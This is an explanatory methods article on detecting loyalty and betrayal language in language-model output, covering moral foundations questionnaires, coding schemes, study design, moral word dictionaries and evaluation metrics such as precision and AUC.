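# Detecting loyalty and betrayal language in model-generated text with moral foundation dictionaries and classifiers

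## Loyalty as a moral foundation and the ways it is measured

According to moral foundations theory, a theory in psychology, moral judgement rests on several distinct concerns. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out the theory in 2004 and proposed five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (often called "purity"). The theory was first used to describe people, but researchers now also use it to code text written by language models. Loyalty is the concern with standing by one's group and condemning those who betray it, and detecting loyalty language means looking for this concern in a model's output.

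### The five foundations, and what loyalty covers

*A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) lists the theory's four main claims: some moral concerns are innate, culture shapes them, people reach most moral judgements quickly and automatically, and people hold several moral principles that can conflict. The theory is descriptive, so it doesn't address whether loyalty should count for as much as care.

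Each foundation pairs a virtue with a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. Psychologists call care and fairness the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are the binding foundations because they hold groups together and tie people to institutions. In the United States, liberals tend to score slightly higher on the individualizing foundations and conservatives higher on the binding ones, which is one reason loyalty scores attract political interest.

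According to moral foundations theory, loyalty evolved because it helped people form coalitions that hold together. In this account, threats to the group originally triggered it, and sports teams and nations trigger it now. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) describes the feelings involved as unity with fellow members, guilt at being tempted to betray them, and a sense of treachery when someone else betrays the group. Older work calls the foundation "ingroup".

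The group can be almost any size. *Moral foundations vignettes* (Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues, 2015) describes disloyal acts against a family, a country, a sports team, a school and a company. *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, a study of Chinese college students, narrows the group to two people, with the example of someone who fails to stand up for another person when others unfairly rally against them. *Parenting styles and Chinese preschoolers' moral sensitivity* leaves out nations and institutions and uses acts that small children would recognise, giving away a secret and helping the opposing team. These choices matter for text analysis because a story about a friend who keeps a secret and a speech about dying for one's country both belong under loyalty but may share very few words.

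### Asking directly

The oldest way to measure the foundations is to survey people. The standard instrument is the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (MFQ) of Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008). It has 30 scored items, six for each foundation, and two more for detecting inattentive respondents. In the first part, respondents rate how relevant each consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One loyalty item is "Whether or not someone did something to betray his or her group." In the second part, they rate their agreement with statements, also from 0 to 5. The loyalty statements concern pride in one's country's history, loyalty to family members who have done wrong, and whether being a team player matters more than expressing oneself.

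A respondent's loyalty score is the total or the mean of their answers to six items. The self-scoring form uses the total, which runs from 0 to 30, while researchers often report the mean. A respondent who answers 3, 4 and 4 to the relevance items and 2, 3 and 2 to the statements has a total of 18 and a mean of 3.0. On the self-scoring form, the average politically moderate American has a total of 16.0 for loyalty (a mean of about 2.7) and 20.2 for care (about 3.4). Two of the six loyalty items mention the respondent's country, one mentions family, and none mentions a friend.

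*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) revised the questionnaire using data from 25 populations. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, and describes the societies most psychology respondents have come from.) The new version, the MFQ-2, has 36 new items and six foundations. It keeps loyalty as a single foundation but splits fairness into equality, the even sharing of goods and chances, and proportionality, reward in line with contribution. Respondents now rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well), and the score for a foundation is the mean of its items (Aksoy, 2024, *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*). A loyalty score of 3 is the midpoint of the MFQ-2 scale but somewhat above the midpoint of the MFQ scale, so raw scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

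Both questionnaires deal mostly with principles. To measure judgements of concrete acts, Clifford and colleagues wrote the Moral Foundations Vignettes, 132 short scenarios that each describe someone violating one foundation. Every vignette begins with "You see", and respondents rate the act on a five-point scale from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong". A loyalty example is "You see a mayor saying that the neighboring town is a much better town." Respondents in the validation study also picked the main reason each act was wrong. Clifford and colleagues kept a vignette only if at least 60% of respondents picked the intended foundation and fewer than 20% picked any other single foundation.

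The loyalty vignettes cover a narrower subject than the loyalty foundation. In testing, the researchers found that a good vignette needs a public act, a rival group, and an actor whom others see as a member or spokesperson of the group being let down. They also avoided open harm, to keep the vignettes distinct from the care foundation. The resulting violations are fairly mild. Respondents rated their wrongness at 2.0 on average on a scale from 0 to 4, the lowest of any foundation, compared with 2.8 for sanctity violations. A low wrongness rating for a disloyal act may therefore reflect the kind of disloyalty in the vignettes as much as the respondent's values. Several of the scenarios are also specifically American. For a Polish sample, *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* had to replace a US ambassador who jokes in Great Britain about stupid Americans with a Polish ambassador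 in Germany.

All of these instruments record ratings that people give when asked. Questionnaire and vignette ratings agree only in part, so a person can sincerely rate loyalty as very relevant to morality and still see little wrong with a disloyal act in a vignette. When Clifford and colleagues used the MFQ scales to predict scores on the loyalty vignettes, MFQ loyalty was the strongest predictor, with a standardized coefficient of .41. With the other foundations held equal, a respondent one standard deviation higher on MFQ loyalty scored about four tenths of a standard deviation higher on the vignettes. All five MFQ scales together accounted for 34% of the variation in vignette scores.

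Researchers can also give the MFQ to a language model. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 and PaLM each item as a separate prompt, with a list of the allowed ratings and an example answer. They varied the example so that it would not bias the result, repeated each item 50 times, and scored the most common answer with the usual key. This produces a loyalty score in the same form as a person's, but the two scores may not mean the same thing.

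### Disputes about the theory

Psychologists disagree about how many foundations there are and whether they are the same everywhere, and this affects every measure of loyalty. If five separate concerns lie behind people's MFQ answers, a statistical model with five factors should reproduce the correlations among the items. The five-factor model fits better than models with fewer factors, but still poorly. On the comparative fit index, where researchers commonly look for at least .95, the original international sample reached .824, and Zakharin and Bates list many later samples that did worse. Their own model, which they developed and then replicated on data from countries including the United States, Australia and China (11,496 respondents in all), has seven foundations and splits loyalty into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country. Some of that split could come from the choice of items, since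 two of the six loyalty items are about the nation, but it fits the everyday observation that devoted family members are not always patriots. Zakharin and Bates also cite work that found only two dimensions in MFQ answers, and work in which scores shifted over time and seemed to follow people's politics, whereas according to the theory the foundations shape politics.

The original questionnaire also performs poorly across cultures. A study of a short form of the MFQ in 27 countries found that response patterns differed too much for scores to be meaningfully compared, and Atari and colleagues add that the loyalty items are typically not very consistent with one another in less WEIRD populations. They developed the MFQ-2 in response, and it seems to be an improvement. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) gives reliabilities between .73 and .95 across nations, where 1 would mean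 perfectly consistent items. Better measurement does not remove the differences between cultures, though. According to UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, loyalty and purity were least endorsed in WEIRD nations and much more prominent in places such as Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco.

Voelkel and Brandt (2019), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, changed the groups named in the items and found that the link between loyalty and political ideology changed with them. Harper and Rhodes take this as a sign that the familiar association of loyalty with conservatism may be partly due to items about one's country. Voelkel and Brandt also noted a limitation of their method, which is that a reworded item may measure how much respondents like the group rather than how much they value loyalty.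 The same problem applies to text. If a model writes warmly about a trade union and coolly about an army, a single loyalty score will not separate how favorably it writes about those groups from how favorably it writes about loyalty in general.

### Reading what a model writes

Instead of asking questions, researchers can score existing text with three kinds of tool. A word list, such as the Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD), scores a text by the number or share of its words that are listed under loyalty, including "solidarity" and "traitor". A trained classifier is a model that researchers train on human-labelled texts to predict whether a new text expresses the loyalty foundation. A prompted labeller is a general language model that receives a description of loyalty, the text, and at most a few worked examples, and returns a label.

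Dictionaries and classifiers can detect moral considerations that a text raises without being asked about them. If a user asks a chatbot whether to report a cousin who has been claiming benefits dishonestly, one answer might discuss the legal risk and the cost to other taxpayers, while another might open with what family members owe each other. Only the second answer brings up loyalty, although the user didn't ask for a rating of it. A high loyalty score shows that an answer mentions loyalty, but determining whether the answer endorses it takes further analysis.

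The main reason to score free-form output is that users of language models read advice, explanations, stories and summaries, and very few of them will ever see a model fill in a questionnaire. A model's questionnaire ratings matter to them only to the extent that they match what it writes elsewhere. There is some evidence that moral emphasis can carry over from one task to another and affect what a model does. Abdulhai and colleagues wrote prompts that pushed a version of GPT-3 towards one foundation at a time, then had it take part in a dialogue about giving to charity. It gave 39% less with a prompt that stressed harm than with one that stressed loyalty. The researchers chose the prompts that had the strongest effect, and the model is now several generations old, so the figure is weak evidence of how today's systems behave without such prompts.

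Unlike questionnaires, text requires the scorer to recognise the moral concern before scoring it. Clifford and colleagues kept words such as "betrayal" out of their vignettes so that respondents would have to work out what was wrong, so a word list would probably find nothing to count in the sentence about the mayor. Zangari and colleagues note more generally that word lists often miss moral judgements that depend on context, and more capable tools also make mistakes. Any score of model text therefore needs a statement of how often the tool is right.

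### Precision, recall and AUC

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 model answers, careful human readers find 100 that are about loyalty, and a tool flags 120 of the same 1,000.

| | About loyalty | Not about loyalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 840 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are about loyalty, here 60 / 120, or 50%. Recall is the share of loyalty texts that the tool flags, here 60 / 100, or 60%. Researchers often combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 0.55. Accuracy is much less useful because the tool gets 900 of the 1,000 answers right, the same number as a tool that never flags anything.

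Many tools give each text a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a text is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. AUC ("area under the curve") summarizes performance without a fixed threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen loyalty text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-loyalty text, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For example, if two loyalty texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three other texts score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the loyalty text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

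A tool can have a good AUC but poor precision, especially when the target is rare. The tool in the table wrongly flags 60 of 900 unrelated answers, or about 6.7%. If it had the same error rates in a collection where only 20 of 1,000 answers were about loyalty, it would correctly flag 12 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 65 of the other 980. Its precision would fall from 50% to about 16%, while its AUC would stay the same. Precision measured on one collection is therefore a poor estimate of precision on another where loyalty is more or less common. All these figures also depend on which answers human readers judged to be about loyalty before the tool ran.

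## Deciding what counts as loyalty language and collecting the text

Before scoring anything, a researcher has to decide what to count. An answer can mention loyalty without taking a side, endorse it, or reject it in favor of something else, and it can do any of these by naming either loyalty or betrayal. A model can score high on one count and low on another.

### Mention, endorsement and rejection

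A workable scheme has four codes. The coder marks an answer "not raised" if loyalty never appears as a consideration, "raised" if it appears but the answer takes no position, "endorsed" if the answer favors loyalty over other considerations, and "rejected" if it favors another consideration over loyalty. The coder records the pole in a separate column. The table applies the scheme to six invented answers to one question: "My friend takes money from the till at the shop where we both work. Should I report him?"

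| Answer | Code | Pole |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Theft is a crime, and your manager will probably find out anyway." | Not raised | None |
| 2. "If your manager asks, you would have to lie, and lying is wrong." | Not raised | None |
| 3. "Part of you wants to stand by him and part of you wants to speak up. Both make sense." | Raised | Loyalty |
| 4. "Don't go behind his back. Ask him to return the money first." | Endorsed | Betrayal |
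| 5. "Loyalty should not come before honesty. Report him." | Rejected | Loyalty |
| 6. "He has betrayed everyone who works there with you. Report him." | Endorsed | Betrayal |

Four of the six answers mention loyalty, but only two endorse it. The pole doesn't reliably show whether an answer endorses loyalty, since both endorsements name betrayal and the only rejection names loyalty. Coders may well disagree about the fifth answer, because someone can value loyalty highly and still rank it below honesty. It is coded as rejected here because the code records which value the answer ranks first. A researcher who wants to distinguish ranking loyalty second from considering it worthless needs a fifth code.

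*The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) codes the side separately. It contains annotations for 38,000 pairs of a question and a chatbot's reply. For each pair, an annotator wrote a "rule of thumb", a one-sentence moral rule that applies to the reply, then marked which foundations the rule draws on and whether the reply agrees with the rule, disagrees with it, or does neither. In one pair, the chatbot would kill the love of its life for a million dollars. The annotator wrote that killing your significant other is wrong, labeled that rule harm and betrayal, and marked the reply as disagreeing with it. Because the foundation labels describe the annotator's rule, the reply is filed under betrayal although it mentions only money. That labeling is too broad for a study of what a model brings up by itself, but the separate question about agreement is worth copying.

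Many studies measure only mention. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) does this by scoring how close the words in a model's justifications are to each foundation's virtue and vice words. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) measures something similar but calls it "endorsement". It treats the highest-scoring 20% of tweets as containing a foundation, so a tweet that mocks an appeal to patriotism could count as endorsing loyalty. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (2023), a survey of language-processing research, already separates work on a speaker's moral stance from work that predicts which values a text expresses.

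Another option is to infer endorsement from the advice. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models dilemmas that each paired a foundation with a possible action, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the model's advice favored the action. A model's score for a foundation is the share of dilemmas in which it recommends an action that fits the foundation or advises against one that doesn't. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 random answers by hand. The method is simple, but it measures only what a model recommends, not why. If reporting the friend is the disloyal action, the sixth answer in the table counts against loyalty, even though it argues only that the friend betrayed his colleagues.

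### Where loyalty ends and other foundations begin

Researchers give annotators definitions of loyalty that differ in how large the group is. *What does a text classifier learn about morality* (2023) defines loyalty as putting one's "inner circle" first, and *Acquiring Background Knowledge to Improve Moral Value Prediction* (2017) defines it by group affiliation and solidarity. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), a collection of everyday social rules, refers to obligations to "group, family, and nation" and gives the example of a cheerleader who boos her own team. In *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), Trager, Ziabari and colleagues describe cooperation within the group and competition with outsiders, and list patriotism and self-sacrifice as virtues and abandonment, cheating and treason as vices.

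All of these definitions involve a tie to particular people, so it is reasonable to count a reason as loyalty only if it depends on such a tie. Three questions help with the difficult cases.

- Does the obligation come from rank, law or tradition? Then it is authority. *Social Chemistry 101* gives the example of walking away while your boss is talking to you. "The staff handbook says you must report theft" is authority, and "you owe it to the people on your shift" is loyalty.
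- Would the reason apply just as well to a stranger? If it concerns suffering, it is care. "He could lose his flat" is care, and "he'd stand by you" is loyalty.
- Does the reason appeal to equal treatment, rights or what people deserve? Then it is fairness, which Trager and colleagues split into equality and proportionality, as the MFQ-2 does. "Everyone else works for their pay" is fairness.

An answer can contain several of these reasons. For example, "He's your friend, and losing this job would crush him" should get both the loyalty and care labels. *Social Chemistry 101* let annotators choose any number of foundations, including none.

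Coders should also classify the act rather than the word. "Cheating" is the vice in the fairness foundation, and *Social Chemistry 101* puts copying in an exam under fairness, but cheating on a spouse is usually a matter of loyalty. Text can also express loyalty without using a loyalty word. In an example from the coding guide by Trager and colleagues, a fan writes that it's their team forever, whether the score is 10-0 or 0-10. Implicit cases like this one require more guesswork, so annotators using the guide record whether they are very, somewhat or not confident in each label.

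### What a wider definition does to the counts

The Moral Integrity Corpus defines loyalty much more broadly. Its annotation instructions define loyalty as "wanting unity and seeing people keep promises or obligations to an in-group", and betrayal as including wanting to see people lie. The example rules include that you shouldn't flake on your friends, that you should trust your spouse, and that hanging up on someone is rude. Annotators also had to pass a qualifying test in which the correct foundation for "Lying is wrong" was loyalty. Ziems and colleagues found no single definition of any foundation in the psychological literature, so they built working definitions from longer discussions.

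Under this definition, the second answer in the table, which objects to lying to the manager, becomes an endorsement of loyalty. This raises mentions from four to five and endorsements from two to three. The fifth answer is even harder to classify, because "loyalty should not come before honesty" rejects loyalty to a friend but endorses honesty, which also counts as loyalty under the qualifying test. If a model often recommends telling the truth, its loyalty count under this definition may mostly measure how often it recommends honesty.

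The same corpus also narrows loyalty by including privacy in its definition of authority. Its qualifying test places sharing medical information without permission under authority. The study of Chinese preschoolers, by contrast, treated giving away a secret as disloyal. An answer that says "he told you in confidence" could therefore fall under either foundation depending on the instructions, so loyalty rates from two corpora are comparable only if the definitions match.

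### Collecting the answers

Topic strongly affects how often loyalty comes up. By majority vote, annotators labeled 598 of the 16,123 comments in the Reddit corpus (3.7%) as expressing loyalty. The share is about 7% in a forum for relationship advice and 0.4% in one for nostalgia. Trager and colleagues oversampled comments that seemed likely to have moral content, so even the 3.7% is not a natural rate. Ziems and colleagues similarly kept only chatbot exchanges in which the question and the reply each contained a word from a moral dictionary. Such samples are useful for training a classifier but can't show how often a model brings up loyalty in ordinary use. To compare models, a researcher should give them all the same prompts and keep every answer.

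Whole answers are the better unit for coding endorsement, while sentences are useful for finding where loyalty comes up. Suppose an answer reads "Loyalty to a friend matters. But it should not come before honesty." Coding each sentence gives one endorsement and one rejection, but coding the whole answer gives a rejection, which is how a reader would take it. The coder should also see the prompt, because an answer like "Yes, you should" is impossible to code without the question. Trager and colleagues had annotators label comments without the original post, mainly because the posts were long, and acknowledged that this left some comments ambiguous.

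Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a single answer to a prompt may not be typical. Collecting several answers per prompt solves this, but twenty answers to one dilemma are not independent evidence, because they share whatever is peculiar to that dilemma. It is safer to average the scores of the answers to each dilemma first, then average across dilemmas.

Longer answers are more likely to mention loyalty because they contain more sentences. If every sentence had an independent 5% chance of mentioning it, a four-sentence answer would do so about 19% of the time and a sixteen-sentence answer about 56% of the time. A model that writes longer answers would then seem to favor loyalty language more than one that writes shorter answers, even if both used it at the same rate per sentence. Asking every model for the same length removes most of the problem, and reporting the average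 length helps readers judge how much remains.

Refusals need their own category. If a model refuses 30 of 100 prompts and mentions loyalty in 35 of the other 70 answers, its mention rate is 35% of prompts or 50% of answers given. Counting refusals as "not raised" makes a model that refuses often look like one that rarely mentions loyalty. Dropping them without reporting it may leave the sample without the most sensitive dilemmas.

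Models also repeat the question. If a user asks "Would I be a traitor if I reported him?" and the answer begins "It's understandable to worry about being a traitor", a word count will include betrayal language that came from the user. Trager and colleagues told annotators to treat a retweet as an endorsement of the original message, which may be sensible for Twitter but would be a mistake for a chatbot that restates a question. The best way to prevent this problem is to write prompts without loyalty or betrayal words. Where that is impossible, coders can ignore restated passages, and the researcher can run a second version of the prompt without the word to see how much the count falls.

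### Paired designs

In a paired design, the researcher collects two texts that differ only in the condition under study and compares them. For example, the researcher could ask a model the theft question about "my friend" and about "a coworker I barely know". If seven of ten answers mention loyalty in the first version and two of ten in the second, the difference for that dilemma is 50 percentage points. Some dilemmas prompt more talk of loyalty than others, but this affects both texts in a pair, so it largely cancels out.

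A pair works only if its two versions differ in one respect. Replacing "my friend" with "my boss" changes both closeness and rank, so the result would mix loyalty with authority. Details about the user should stay fixed too. Simmons found that models adapt their justifications to the user's apparent identity, which *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes as "moral mimicry".

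Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLMs’ Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*, paired human-written texts with models' versions of them to study how a model's edits affect moral language. Twelve open models with between about 4 and 9 billion parameters revised, rewrote or continued each text. Four of the models were "abliterated", meaning altered so that they would not refuse requests. In some prompts, the researchers asked only for the edit. In others, they asked the model to emphasize any moral dimension it found, or to intensify or diminish one named foundation. They ran each prompt at a low and a high randomness setting, and the setting made little difference.

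To score the texts, they used ME2-BERT, a trained classifier that gives each foundation a score between 0 and 1. They kept only texts for which its labels exactly matched those of human annotators. This left 10,490 of 80,700 texts with moral labels, to which they added the same number of non-moral ones. They then measured the change in each score after a transformation that gives extra weight to crossing 0.5, the usual threshold for saying that a foundation is present:

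φ(x) = x + 0.5 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5)))

The shift is φ(after) minus φ(before), averaged over the five foundations or reported for one of them. If a loyalty score rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the shift is about 0.43. An equal rise from 0.1 to 0.3 gives a shift of only about 0.25, because the score stays below the threshold.

When the models were given no moral instruction, revising and rewriting texts barely changed the overall strength of moral language, with average shifts between −0.03 and 0.05, while continuing texts raised it by between 0.22 and 0.45. Revised and rewritten versions of the non-moral texts stayed largely neutral, but when the models continued these texts, they all tended to add moral content, mostly authority and loyalty. Low starting scores don't explain the difference, because the revised texts had the same room to rise. The source material might explain part of the difference,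 since much of it was political news and social media, where a natural continuation may well bring in governments and opposing sides.

Every model increased loyalty language when prompted to, with shifts of 0.24 to 0.68 for revisions and 0.40 to 0.87 for continuations. The shifts for the other foundations were similar, so the models seem about as able to intensify loyalty as any other foundation. Reducing a foundation was harder. When the prompt asked for a continuation that played down the named foundation, ten of the twelve models still raised moral scores on average.

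These results show only whether a text mentions loyalty or betrayal, because ME2-BERT gives the two one joint score. A continuation that condemns blind loyalty could raise that score as much as one that praises a loyal soldier. The selection of texts guarantees correct labels only for the originals, and the classifier may make more mistakes on what the models wrote. On the selected texts, its loyalty labels agreed fairly well with those of another trained classifier (a kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all with those of two tools built on word lists (0.18 and 0.06). With either of those tools, Greco and colleagues might have reached a different conclusion about loyalty.

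Refusals were fairly rare, at about 6% with no moral instruction, 10% with a general instruction to emphasize morality, and 3% with an instruction that named a foundation. The researchers also ran a small test on GPT-4o, which largely preserved the moral content of texts it rewrote and added none to neutral ones. That test didn't cover continuation, where the smaller models had changed the most.

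### A specification to copy

The following plan suits a study of moral advice. The numbers are only a starting point.

- Question: how often does the model raise loyalty, and which side does it take when it does?
- Definition: a reason counts as loyalty if it depends on a tie to a particular person or group. Honesty and promises count only when the answer connects them to such a tie.
- Codes: not raised, raised, endorsed or rejected, with the pole in a separate column. Other foundations may apply to the same answer.
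- Prompts: 40 dilemmas in two versions each, one about a friend and one about a near-stranger, with no loyalty or betrayal words in either.
- Sampling: ten answers to each version, 800 in all, from the same model version at the same settings, with a requested length of 150 words.
- Coding: two people read each whole answer alongside its prompt, without knowing which model wrote it, and ignore passages that restate the question. They code separately so that the researcher can report their agreement.
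- Refusals: a separate category, with a count for each version.
- Results: the mention rate both as a share of all prompts and as a share of answers given, then endorsements and rejections as shares of the answers that raise loyalty. Average within each dilemma first, and report the difference between its two versions.

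## Scoring loyalty with word lists

A word list is the simplest tool for finding loyalty language and the easiest to inspect. It needs no training data, it gives the same result every time, and anyone can check which words produced a score. Most English-language work on moral foundations uses the Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD), its larger second version (MFD 2.0) or the extended version (eMFD). All three follow the same theory, but they can give quite different loyalty scores for the same text.

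### Building the lists

Jesse Graham and Jonathan Haidt created the MFD to compare the moral language of liberal and conservative churches in the United States. Graham and five research assistants collected as many synonyms, antonyms and associations as they could for each foundation, using thesauruses and conversations with colleagues. Graham and Haidt then deleted words that seemed too distant from the foundation or whose main meaning isn't moral. For example, they deleted "just" because it more often means "only" than "fair". They finished the list before reading any of the sermons they meant to score. The version they published in 2009 had 295 entries. *Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022), an early study of moral language in model output, used a version with 324.

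Many entries in the Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) are stems, which match every word that begins with them, so "nation" also matches "national" and "nationalistic". The GDELT Project, which scores news articles with the MFD, lists eleven categories, with a virtue and a vice category for each foundation and one for general morality. Loyalty appears under its older name, as IngroupVirtue and IngroupVice. IngroupVirtue includes "patriot", "group" and the stems "nation" and "communit", and IngroupVice includes "betray".

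The MFD also lists a much less obvious stem, "individual", under betrayal, presumably because independence from the group is the opposite of solidarity. The entry has some basis, since raters who read the sermons found that speakers often used the word to reject group values. But the list also counts a betrayal word in a chatbot answer like "it depends on the individuals involved", which has nothing to do with betrayal.

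Jeremy Frimer and colleagues later built MFD 2.0, partly by looking for words close in meaning to hand-picked ones. It has 2,014 words in ten categories, or about 200 per category, compared with about 32 in the original. Each word belongs to exactly one category, and there is no general morality category. *Secret Keepers* (2024) and *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), two studies of how language models affect people's writing, both give "loyalty", "allegiance" and "follower" as sample entries for loyalty, and "disloyal", "treason" and "enemy" for betrayal.

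Frimer and colleagues tested the list on essays written for the purpose, according to Provalis Research, which publishes a version of it for its text-analysis software. More than 1,000 people from 58 countries wrote essays of about 100 words, each on one of the ten categories. The researchers then compared how frequently each category's words appeared in essays on that category and in the other essays. On average, the new categories were more valid than the old ones. The test is fairly easy, though, because someone told to write about betrayal will probably use the word, but an answer about a friend who steals from a till may involve loyalty without using any such word. Some categories were also weak despite the better average. According to *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, the harm words did not correlate significantly with the care foundation.

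MFD 2.0 is still usually the better choice of the two. Its creators recommend it over the first list, according to *data_dictionary_MFD*, the version in the widely used text-analysis package quanteda. *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* uses it for its coverage and validity.

The eMFD is based on annotations by a crowd instead of experts. The 854 annotators, recruited in the United States, each received news articles with one randomly chosen foundation per article. They highlighted every passage that seemed to them to reflect that foundation. The articles came from ten outlets, including *The New York Times*, Reuters and Breitbart, and dated from November 2016 to January 2017. After incomplete and hurried work was removed, about 36,000 highlights by 510 annotators in 991 articles remained.

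A word's loyalty score in the eMFD is the share of its appearances that fell inside a loyalty highlight. If annotators looking for loyalty saw "ally" 200 times and highlighted it 50 times, its loyalty score would be 0.25. Annotators looking for the other foundations produced the word's other four scores in the same way. The eMFD omits rare words, which leaves 3,270.

Each word also has a sentiment score for every foundation, from −1 to 1. An automatic sentiment tool rated the tone of each highlight, and a word's loyalty sentiment is the average tone of the loyalty highlights that contain it. This score is different from a virtue or vice label. "Ally" could have a negative loyalty sentiment because newspapers mention allies when they report on wars. The dictionary also has a shorter version of 689 words for experiments that need clear examples, in which each word has one foundation and one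 pole.

| | MFD | MFD 2.0 | eMFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 324 stems | 2,014 words | 3,270 words |
| Who chose the words | Psychologists and research assistants | Psychologists, helped by a search for similar words | 510 people highlighting news |
| Where loyalty appears | Ingroup virtue and ingroup vice | Loyalty virtue and loyalty vice | A loyalty score for every word |
| Result for a text | Two counts | Two counts | A mean probability and a mean sentiment |

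The crowd method doesn't depend on the intuitions of a few experts, but its scores come from a few months of American news. It also depends partly on the older list, because the developers used only articles that contained at least one MFD word. In 1,985 further articles, the eMFD's loyalty score correlated at .29 with the loyalty words in MFD 2.0 and at .16 with the betrayal words, the lowest correlation for any of the ten categories (the highest, for harm, was .62). A study that finds more betrayal language with either the eMFD or MFD 2.0 could easily fail to find it with the other.

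A longer list of betrayal words does not necessarily detect betrayal better. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) groups betrayal words into five themes. The first includes "betrayal" but also "stealing", "fraud" and "lying", and later themes include "racism", "abuse", "kill" and "bombings". Some of these acts do betray a group, but most fraud concerns fairness and most killing concerns harm, so counting all these words as betrayal would flag nearly any crime report.

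### The formulas

For the MFD and MFD 2.0, the basic score is a rate. If a text of N words has L loyalty matches and B betrayal matches, then:

loyalty rate = 100 × (L + B) / N

balance = 100 × (L − B) / N

The rate counts loyalty and betrayal words alike, so it measures how often a text mentions either. The balance, virtue minus vice, shows which kind of word is more common. It doesn't show whether an answer endorses loyalty, since an answer can do that by condemning a betrayal. The balance is also zero both for a text with five words of each kind and for a text with none. Researchers should therefore report L and B separately.

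Moral words are rare, even in solemn writing. In quanteda's sample output for George Washington's first inaugural address, only 4.42% of the 1,539 words are on the MFD 2.0 list, and virtue words for care make up 0.58%, or about nine words. If a chatbot used loyalty words at that 0.58% rate, a 150-word answer would contain 0.87 of them on average. If the words also occurred independently of one another, about 42% of answers would contain none. A single answer's score would depend mostly on whether one word happens to appear, so rates are useful mainly as averages over many answers.

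For the eMFD, the usual score is a mean. If M words in the text are on the list and p₁ to p_M are their loyalty probabilities, then:

eMFD loyalty = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) / M

The mean sentiment is also divided by the number of matched words instead of the length of the text, so a long answer with two matched words can score the same as one with sixty. The GDELT Project's *Extended Moral Foundation Dictionary eMFD Added to GCAM* also gives the number of matched words, which users can divide by the length of the article to find what share of the words are moral vocabulary.

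The fourth score, loyalty's share, works with any of the lists:

loyalty share = loyalty score / sum of the scores for all five foundations

Here the loyalty score can be a count of matches or a sum of eMFD probabilities. With the eMFD, means give the same share as sums because M cancels out. The share is undefined when a text contains no listed word, which will happen quite often with short answers and a short list. Excluding these answers can give a different average from counting them as zero, so the researcher has to choose a rule in advance.

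### One sentence, three scores

The sentence "Loyalty to your team matters, but individuals must not betray the public's trust" has 13 words, so each match adds about 7.7 to the rate per 100 words.

Under the MFD, "loyalty" is a virtue word, and "individuals" and "betray" are vice words. The rate is 23.1 and the balance is −7.7, so the sentence looks mostly about betrayal. Without the "individual" entry, the rate would be 15.4 and the balance would be zero. MFD 2.0 gives the same figures if "loyalty" and "betray" are the only words it matches. A list that also counted "team" as a loyalty word would give a rate of 23.1 and a balance of 7.7. Two reasonable lists can therefore give the sentence balances with opposite signs because of one word each.

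The eMFD calculation needs a score for each word. The following scores are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Matched word | Loyalty probability | Sum over five foundations | Loyalty sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| loyalty | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| betray | 0.26 | 0.86 | −0.5 |
| trust | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.0 |
| Total | 0.74 | 2.32 | −0.3 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.77 | −0.1 |

The sentence has an eMFD loyalty score of 0.25 and a slightly negative sentiment. Its loyalty share is 0.74 / 2.32, or 32%.

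A human reader would notice that the sentence ranks the public's trust above loyalty to the team, but none of these scores reflect this. The scores also don't account for the "not" before "betray", and missed negation is a common source of error in word counts.

### Two problems with the share

Loyalty's share of a text's moral words is a popular measure because it removes the effect of length and of how moralistic the text is overall. A serious drawback is that the share can change when the loyalty language doesn't. Suppose two 150-word answers each contain two loyalty words and two words from authority, fairness or sanctity. The first also contains six care words, and the second contains one. Loyalty's share is 20% in the first answer and 40% in the second, although both have the same loyalty rate of 1.3 per 100 words.

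The shares of the five moral foundations always add up to 100%, so a rise in one means a fall in at least one other. A model that expresses a lot of sympathy will therefore have a low loyalty share, even if it talks about loyalty as often as other models do. If one model has a higher care share and a lower loyalty share than another, both results may reflect a single difference between the models.

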